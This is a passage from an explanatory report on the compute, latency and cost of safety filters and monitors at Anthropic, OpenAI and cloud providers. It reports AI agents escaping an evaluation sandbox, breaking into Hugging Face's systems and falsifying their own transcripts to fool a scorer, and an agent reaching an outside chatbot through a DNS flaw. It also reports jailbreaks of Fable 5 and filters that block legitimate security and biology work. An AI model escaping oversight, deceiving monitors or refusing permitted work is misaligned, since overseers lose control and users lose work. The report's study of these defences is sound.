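Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system makes decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. It flagged fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated, so users would have noticed almost none of the probe's false alarms.

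The cascade formula also explains the reduction in compute. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055 × 1, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is lower by a factor of about eight, in line with the paper's figure.

The first stage is thus tied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the second could in principle guard any model. The two are still linked in training, because the experimental probe was trained on labels from a separate, full-sized classifier that takes more compute to run.

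### Comparing the four systems

The table shows computation relative to the older two-classifier design, so 100 means as much computation as that design used, not a doubling of Claude's own computation.

| System | Protected model | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
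| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, with 14 more refusals per 100,000 queries than the cascade. The measurements also differ, since the final figure comes from a month of shadow deployment and the others from the first week of live use.

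Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which tested different classifiers on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.073% for its later version of the same design, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

The overhead of about 1% also isn't directly comparable with the original 23.7%, because it is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the original figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus is a larger model, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage to its compute. The change of model doesn't affect the fall in the filter's own compute, from 100 to 3.5.

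The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. In about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the older design, and each query were independent, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence that the redesign helped overall, but the ranking of the three later systems depends on only a few attacks.

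Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The better guidance and larger reward probably made the test harder to withstand, while the lower pay for partial success may have reduced the number of attacks that counted as high-risk. The protected model changed too, but the paper argues that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

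### Handing a flagged request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters covering much more than weapons. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the company worried that criminals would use it for cyberattacks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages: a check on internal activations, then a classifier that makes the final decision. Claude Opus 5, a later model, also uses a probe on every request, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

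In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that the user would see a notice. The same applied to suspected distillation attempts, which means attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic called this fallback a far better experience than an outright refusal.

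Fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, so a developer can tolerate more of them. Anthropic therefore set the filters to be stricter than it considered ideal. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons filter's 0.05% is a share of single queries rather than whole sessions, and that filter covers a much narrower range of topics, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

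Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the strictness as a "safety margin". The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier Claude model's.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Keeping the classifier separate has a practical advantage here, because a company can rarely retrain a large model so quickly. However, the new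 classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### What fallback costs legitimate users

The most obvious drawback of a flag is a weaker answer. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes others. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the filter again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. The filters also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never wrote can trigger them. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flag then pauses the conversation.

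Fallback also requires extra computation, because the weaker model can't reuse Fable's KV cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic gives customers a credit for this and charges for the new answer at the weaker model's rates. If the filter stops Fable partway through a reply, the customer pays for the input and for the tokens that had already appeared. If it stops a request before any reply, the customer pays nothing when the flag is for cybersecurity but does pay when it is for biology or distillation. Anthropic says this charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. Programs that call the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless their developers have set up a fallback.

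Outside testers had trouble measuring what Fable 5 could do because some of the answers they received came from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench, so a score on that test measures Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

Security professionals complained most loudly, and SC Media quotes two of them. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

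Only some of the blocks that security professionals face are mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. In its cyber rules, Anthropic classifies secure coding and debugging as harmless and counts any block on them as a false positive. It deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It also blocks a large share of work that it considers low-risk, as part of its safety margin. A false positive rate based on these rules would therefore exclude many of the blocks that penetration testers would complain about.

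Some testing suggests that the strict filters made attacks harder. In an automated test of simple offensive tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. But the UK government's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the method to some multi-step actions but had not completed a long attack.

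The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the strict settings in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model without the filters, so the realistic alternative was using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This argument is persuasive for people who rarely trigger the filters, but it offers little to biologists, because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus at launch.

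Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

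For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction to a policy change: the new model may search for vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. According to the model's system card, its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

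A penetration tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request, so a more accurate classifier would not solve the tester's problem. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore began offering programmes that vet security professionals and life scientists and give those approved access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters for their field.

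## OpenAI's reasoning models as reviewers: 16% to 20% of compute

OpenAI's internal reviewer, Safety Reasoner, can apply a new rule as soon as someone has written it, whereas Anthropic had to rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier to loosen its biology filter. Safety Reasoner is a language model that receives a written policy along with the content to judge. It reasons in text about whether the content breaks the policy, then gives a verdict. In October 2025 OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

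OpenAI's checks use far more compute than Anthropic's weapons filter, which adds roughly 1%. In some product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. In August 2026, OpenAI also began using a broader system to monitor its own models during training and testing. This system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running the models, as opposed to updating their weights).

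### Reading the policy instead of learning it from examples

An ordinary classifier learns to tell harmful content from harmless content using thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy. The policy itself is never part of its input. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, gathering the examples can be slow and expensive, and every change of policy requires retraining.

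Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it judges something. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched that of human experts, so it learned how to apply policies in general. A gaming forum could give the open version a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could give it one on fake reviews. Either could reword its policy and apply the new wording straight away.

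The written reasoning also helps developers see why the model flagged something and where a policy is unclear, but they can't rely on it completely. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the open models warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

The method takes extra time and compute because the model writes out new reasoning for every item. OpenAI recommends it when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than a fast answer.

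### How accurate the reviewers are

For its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. It also reported F1 scores on two public collections of labelled text. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
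|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show the general-purpose models that OpenAI turned into the open reviewers. Training them to apply policies raised the larger model's score on the main test by almost 14 percentage points. The smaller reviewer has about a sixth of the larger one's parameters but scored less than 3 points lower. It also slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's much more capable general reasoning model. On the public collections the differences were small, and gpt-5-thinking outscored both open reviewers on ToxicChat.

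The best model failed the main test almost half the time, but passing requires applying every policy correctly. If a model applied each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

All six models are reasoning models, so the table can't show whether reasoning beats an ordinary classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, and suggests training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The main argument for Safety Reasoner is therefore that its policy can be changed quickly. The technical report gives no response times, and an F1 score doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms.

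### Reviewing only part of the traffic

Having Safety Reasoner review everything would be too slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses cascades. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content on these subjects. OpenAI sets them for high recall, so that they miss little relevant content. Deciding whether a message concerns biology is much easier than deciding whether it breaks a detailed biology policy. Safety Reasoner then makes the policy decision, sorting the model's output into detailed categories that determine how the system responds.

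When OpenAI's systems generate images or Sora 2 videos, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and can block it before generation finishes. In some other cases, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so users don't wait for the review, and intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies and gives Safety Reasoner relatively large amounts of compute to apply them carefully. It adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice. This reverses the order of sequential design, because OpenAI starts with a check that uses a lot of compute and can reduce the amount later.

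The 16% figure comes from the launches that used the largest share of compute for review, so it is a peak rather than an average. In its announcement, OpenAI did not quantify how far the share fell after a launch or how much harmless work the stricter policies blocked.

### Monitoring models before their release

OpenAI also uses reasoning models to monitor its own AI agents. Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after they ended. It looked for conduct that went against the user's intentions or company rules and passed suspicious cases to people.

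In July 2026, agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products, which it wasn't using in the evaluation, would have detected the agents' conduct as unsafe.

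OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains why. The company had mainly monitored internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Its new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a model then unreleased, the rules cover all tool use. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

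The new system is also a cascade. Classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and pause, even if everyone follows the rules. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens in an hour.

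The rule for how staff respond to alerts may matter as much as the detectors. On 27 June, weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. As Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the August rule, an alert serious enough to page the teams leads to a pause unless someone can show it is false. OpenAI thus accepts interrupting harmless work more often so that fewer warnings are ignored.

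### What the 20% measures and who pays it

The 16% and 20% figures differ partly because the first is a share of total compute and the second is a percentage of the compute being monitored. If "total compute" means the product's own computation plus the safety reasoning, then the safety reasoning uses 16/84, or about 19%, as much compute as the product itself, which is close to the 20% figure. The systems do different jobs, however, since one checks content in products and the other monitors what agents do during research.

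The cascade formula suggests where the 20% might come from. If the activation classifiers use almost no compute, as is true of Anthropic's probe, nearly all the overhead must come from the investigators. The overhead would be 20% if the system escalated a fifth of all activity and each investigation took as much compute as the activity it examined, or if the system escalated 5% and each investigation took four times as much. The August announcement doesn't give the escalated share or the compute used per investigation. It does say that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, so 20% is a rough estimate of the average.

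The figure also doesn't show what share of OpenAI's total compute goes to monitoring, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute the system covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the 20% figure, monitoring would add 2% to total compute if the system covered a tenth of the company's work, and 10% if it covered half.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If all of this went to monitoring at a 20% overhead, the monitored work would make up between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute. Some of the shifted compute presumably went to other safety work, so the monitored share is probably smaller.

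The Next Web reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the monitoring an internal research cost that the company will not pass on to customers. Most of the direct burden therefore falls on OpenAI's researchers, who have less compute for training. Customers may still be affected indirectly if monitoring delays new models. Some of the spending also serves research, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company uses the monitoring of training and internal deployment to measure how well its models behave.

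### What adding the monitoring late cost

The August changes interrupted a lot of work. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

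Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably also spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the records for its independent investigation, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

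Earlier monitoring might have prevented much of this. Henry, in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own, made when it already knew the details of the incident. A page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they had let the evaluation continue.

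The agents might also have behaved differently under closer monitoring. METR found that they had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, believing a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. Classifiers that read activations don't depend on the transcript, which is an advantage of building them into the system that runs the model.

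If OpenAI had planned monitoring from the start, it would still have spent the 20% of compute on it, and would have started sooner. The added harm from retrofitting was the break-in, the investigation and the interruption, and monitoring caused only part of the interruption. OpenAI was also strengthening the isolation of its research systems in those weeks, and it told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. No published figure separates the burden of adding monitoring from that of the other changes, and OpenAI has no comparable project with monitoring planned from the start, so we can't tell from this case how much planning would have saved.

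OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached the Critical level. The company did not decide that Astra might have reached that level until after the break-in, which a different model had driven. Safeguards that depend on a test result offer little protection when the test itself is dangerous, as it was in this evaluation.

In September OpenAI took a position closer to integrated design. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

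### The monitoring system in use

On 20 September, an agent working on a search task in training used a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards. Detection was well within the August target, but if the 30-minute rule for staff applied to this alert, they overran it by about two hours.

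OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This second pause weakens the argument that planned monitoring would have prevented the first. Monitoring can show early that the isolation has a hole, but engineers still have to find and close it.

OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. If its monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it now stops the work and pages the security team. A central control can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The delay comes from caching. The servers store the result of a permission check for a while instead of repeating it, which saves time but lets a model continue briefly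 after its permission has ended. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If the central control itself fails, research work on frontier models stops.

In October OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the detailed account of its monitoring that it had promised in August. It describes four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered most internal and external uses of OpenAI's models, including every internal use that involves tools. The 20% estimate dates from August, when the monitoring requirement covered much less.

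OpenAI has also moved its frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. Isolation alone is therefore unlikely to remove the need for monitoring.

The share of compute used for review may also change because the automated investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests will become less informative. The researchers found that better base models and some architecture changes let a model reason more without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give it more control over what it writes. They call their measures of both effects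 imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI would then have to rely more on activations and the agents' actions, and the August figure is little guide to how much compute that would take.

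## Wait for the verdict or stream at once: settings in cloud services and developer kits

Anthropic and OpenAI decide when the checks on their own models run. A developer who builds a product on a rented model usually makes that decision with a setting. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI have different defaults, but all offer a mode in which the user waits until a check has passed the text and another in which the text appears at once and the verdict comes later.

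### What each product does by default

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, it collects part of the reply in a buffer, runs a filter on it, and releases it as a chunk if it passes. Developers can switch to the Asynchronous Filter option, which sends every token immediately while the filter runs in the background. Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and the stream then stops.

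Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also waits by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once a scan finds a problem. AWS states no limit on how much text can reach the user before then. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, for example by replacing an email address with a placeholder. AWS gives no reason, but masking has to change the text before the user receives it.

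NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, turns streaming off by default for checked replies, so it normally checks the whole reply before showing any of it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows that another setting, stream_first, is on by default, so once a developer turns streaming on, the user receives tokens before the check runs on them. A developer who wants to stream only checked text has to turn streaming on and stream_first off.

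OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, checks the user's request while the agent runs by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check rejects the request. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the checks to finish. The kit's output checks read only the final reply. OpenAI also publishes a separate library of ready-made checks, which by default completes every check before showing any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

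### One harmful reply under each setting

In the earlier latency example, the first token arrives after 300 ms, the model generates 50 tokens a second, the reply is 500 tokens long and each check takes 150 ms. Suppose the prompt looks harmless, so no check stops it, but tokens 181 to 240 of the reply contain dangerous instructions. A token is about four characters long.

By default, NeMo checks streamed output once it has collected 200 tokens, and carries the last 50 over to the next check. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, which include only the first 20 harmful tokens. Suppose it passes them. If the carried-over tokens count towards the next 200, the second check covers tokens 151 to 350, which include the whole harmful passage, and its verdict arrives 7.4 seconds after the request. By then the user has received about 357 tokens.

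With stream_first off, the user waits 4.4 seconds for the first word, then receives 200 tokens at once, including the 20 harmful tokens that the first check passed. The second check blocks the rest.

| Setting | Harmful tokens already sent at the verdict | Later tokens already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | 0, if one buffer holds enough of the passage for the filter to recognise it | 0 |
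| Azure, asynchronous | 60 | up to about 250 |
| Bedrock, synchronous | 0, on the same condition | 0 |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | depends on the speed of the scan | no stated limit |
| NeMo, streaming defaults | 60 | about 117 |
| NeMo, streaming with stream_first off | 20 | 0 |
| Agents SDK, output check on a streamed reply | 60 | 260 |

Azure's figure is a worst case, but Microsoft's sample of a blocked reply comes close to it. In it, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter reports protected material only after the service has sent nearly 1,000 characters.

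None of these services can remove text from the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers act on the filter's messages, for example by redacting the text. NVIDIA's toolkit puts an error message into the stream, but NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says "the objectionable text might have already been sent to the user".

Removing the text late can still help. At the typical reading speed of 6 tokens a second, the user in the NeMo example has read about 43 tokens when the verdict arrives, and the harmful passage starts at token 181. If the application clears the screen at once, a user who didn't want the passage will probably never read it. Asynchronous checking is much less effective against people looking for dangerous information, because they can record the stream.

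Customers still pay for a reply that a safety check stops. In both modes, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for the reply tokens generated before the filter acted, so under the default setting a customer pays for harmful text that nobody saw. Microsoft also charges for evaluating a prompt that the filter rejects. Blocking earlier costs less. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail rejects a prompt, and the usage record shows no model tokens and one unit of checking. With the Agents SDK's parallel checks, the developer pays for whatever the model did before the verdict.

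### Chunk size and overlap

A larger chunk gives a check more context but keeps the user waiting longer. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as those that detect invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it more likely that a check will miss a violation split across two chunks. In the example above, with stream_first off, 128-token chunks would shorten the wait for the first word from 4.4 seconds to 3.0.

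Overlap makes it less likely that a harmful passage will be split between checks. Without it, one check would read the first 20 harmful tokens and the next would read the other 40, and each part might look harmless. With 50 tokens of overlap, at least one check reads the whole of any passage up to 50 tokens long, though a longer one can still be split. After the first chunk, each check reads 200 tokens, 150 of them new, so the checker does about a third more work.

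Smaller chunks also mean more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, for its agents. A 500-token reply would need about 40 checks at that interval and three at 800 characters.

In a chat, Microsoft's standard filter looks for harmful content in the latest user message. AWS lets developers mark which parts of a conversation to check, such as the newest message, and its content filters skip the rest. Checking less text saves computation, but a filter that reads one message at a time can't recognise a harmful request spread over several.

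### How much delay the checks add

Each point where a check runs adds about 50 to 100 ms, according to Microsoft's setup guide for guardrails. A chat has one check on the prompt and one on the reply. An agent can also have checks on every tool call and every tool response, so ten tool calls would bring the total to 22 checks and add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. AWS's example of a rejected prompt shows 240 ms of guardrail processing in a 721 ms request, but the example illustrates the record's format and is not a benchmark.

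NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a fuller test on a company chatbot, using 215 interactions that NVIDIA put together itself.

| Checks | Average delay | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions to the model | 0.91 s | 75.0% |
| Content safety, on prompt and reply | 1.29 s | 83.0% |
| The above and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89.1% |
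| The above and topic control | 1.44 s | 98.9% |

All the checks together made the average reply 58% slower. The first addition caused most of the delay, adding 0.38 seconds for a gain of 8 percentage points, while topic control added 0.08 seconds and gained almost 10 points. These gains depend on how many of the test questions were off topic, so topic control isn't necessarily the best check to add in general. NVIDIA also doesn't report a false positive rate, which would show how often the extra checks blocked legitimate questions.

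NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average time to first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without, over 20 requests to GPT-4o. NVIDIA measured the streaming figure with stream_first on, so the first token reached the user before any output check had run. The comparison shows how much time a developer saves by not waiting for the check. It doesn't measure the delay when users receive only checked chunks, which would fall between the two figures for most long replies.

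### Judging a reply before it is finished

OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial replies may be harder to evaluate, and *FreoStream* (2026) gives the basic reason: the check lacks the tokens the model hasn't written yet.

Researchers have nevertheless built guards that detect many harmful replies early. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor trained on 29,000 prompts and replies with labels for individual tokens, whereas most guards are trained with one label per reply. After reading 18% of the tokens on average, it scored above 95%, which is comparable to models that read whole replies. That score doesn't distinguish missed harmful replies from false alarms.

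*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports results for ResponseGuard, a guard that rereads the reply after every sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of its stops came within the first 7% of the answer, because harmful answers are usually recognizable from the first sentence or two. At the same setting, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

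If one reply in a thousand were harmful, the guard would interrupt about 300 harmless replies for every harmful one. The researchers chose this threshold to stop harm early. A developer could set a stricter one to interrupt fewer harmless replies, but the guard would then miss more harmful replies or stop them later. The early stops may also depend on the kind of harmful answers in the test. If an attacker asked for a long, innocent introduction, the start of the reply would contain less evidence of harm for the guard to detect.

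Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. *SentGuard* (2026) defines a streaming false positive rate, which counts a harmless reply as a failure if the guard flags it at any point, even if it would have passed the complete text. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of partial texts, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-sentence replies. The real rate would be lower because errors tend to cluster in the same replies. Even so, a guard's accuracy on complete replies is a poor guide to its performance on a stream. Anthropic's probe reduces false alarms by averaging its scores over several tokens.

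A developer can switch modes within a reply. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, an openly released guard, rates each token as safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context. An application could stream safe text immediately and hold back controversial text for a fuller check. ResponseGuard's results offer some evidence that this would work. Setting aside the half of cases in which it was least confident reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. However, half of all traffic is a lot to hold back, and that test didn't involve streaming.

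### When the agent acts before the verdict

Parallel checks are much riskier for agents than for chat, because an application can hide a sentence after the user has received it but may be unable to restore a deleted file or recall an email. Suppose a check on the user's request takes 600 ms. The agent's model produces its first token after 300 ms and needs ten tokens to call a tool that deletes a file. At 50 tokens a second, the call is complete after 480 ms, and the file may be deleted 120 ms before the check rejects the request.

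Developers noticed this soon after OpenAI released the Agents SDK. *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), posted on GitHub, gave the example of an agent that can access a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. An OpenAI developer replied that running both at once was intended, and suggested running the check first in ordinary code. The kit now has a setting that makes the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this setting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

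An agent that waits for the input check can still be unsafe, because that check covers only the user's request and runs only for the first agent in a chain. If an agent later reads a web page that contains malicious instructions, the input check has already finished. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to each tool that can change something. These checks run before the call and can reject it, but they cover only functions the developer has defined, not the kit's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. For actions such as edits and shell commands, OpenAI recommends pausing until a person or a policy approves them.

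The cloud services leave similar gaps. A guardrail attached to a conversation on Bedrock checks prompts and replies but not the arguments of tool calls or the results that tools return. Microsoft offers checks on both for agents, though they are still in preview and run only if the agent's guardrail includes them. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if a developer gives the agent looser settings, the model's stricter ones don't apply.

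### Who bears the risk

Microsoft (2023) introduced its faster mode, the Asynchronous Filter, only for approved, trusted customers, because users might see harmful text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* still listed it as limited to approved customers in October 2024, but now any customer can turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

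Streaming before the verdict shifts some legal risk to the customer. Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over its models' output, but this might not cover protected material that the filter flags after it has been sent. NVIDIA makes the caller responsible for dealing with objectionable text that has already gone out. A developer can add one of these checks to a finished product with a few lines of configuration, but acting on a late verdict takes more planning, because the interface must be able to withdraw text and the agent must be able to undo its steps.

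Even the default modes protect users only while the filter is working. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The service still returns its usual success code and puts an error message among the filter results, so an application that doesn't look for that message will show unchecked text as if it had passed. OpenAI's library of checks also lets the run continue by default when a check fails to execute, though developers can make it raise an error instead.

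For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends that the system refuse an action if its review times out or is unavailable. That would interrupt legitimate work during every outage. Letting requests through keeps the product running, but users usually have no way of knowing that the replies they receive are unchecked.

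## Choosing a filter under a time limit: Airbnb, DoorDash and the BELLS-O benchmark

A developer who turns on a cloud provider's filter accepts whatever delay it adds. Airbnb and DoorDash must check huge volumes of text, with a fraction of a second for most items, so they set the time limit first and then built filters to meet it.

### Airbnb's 200-millisecond limit

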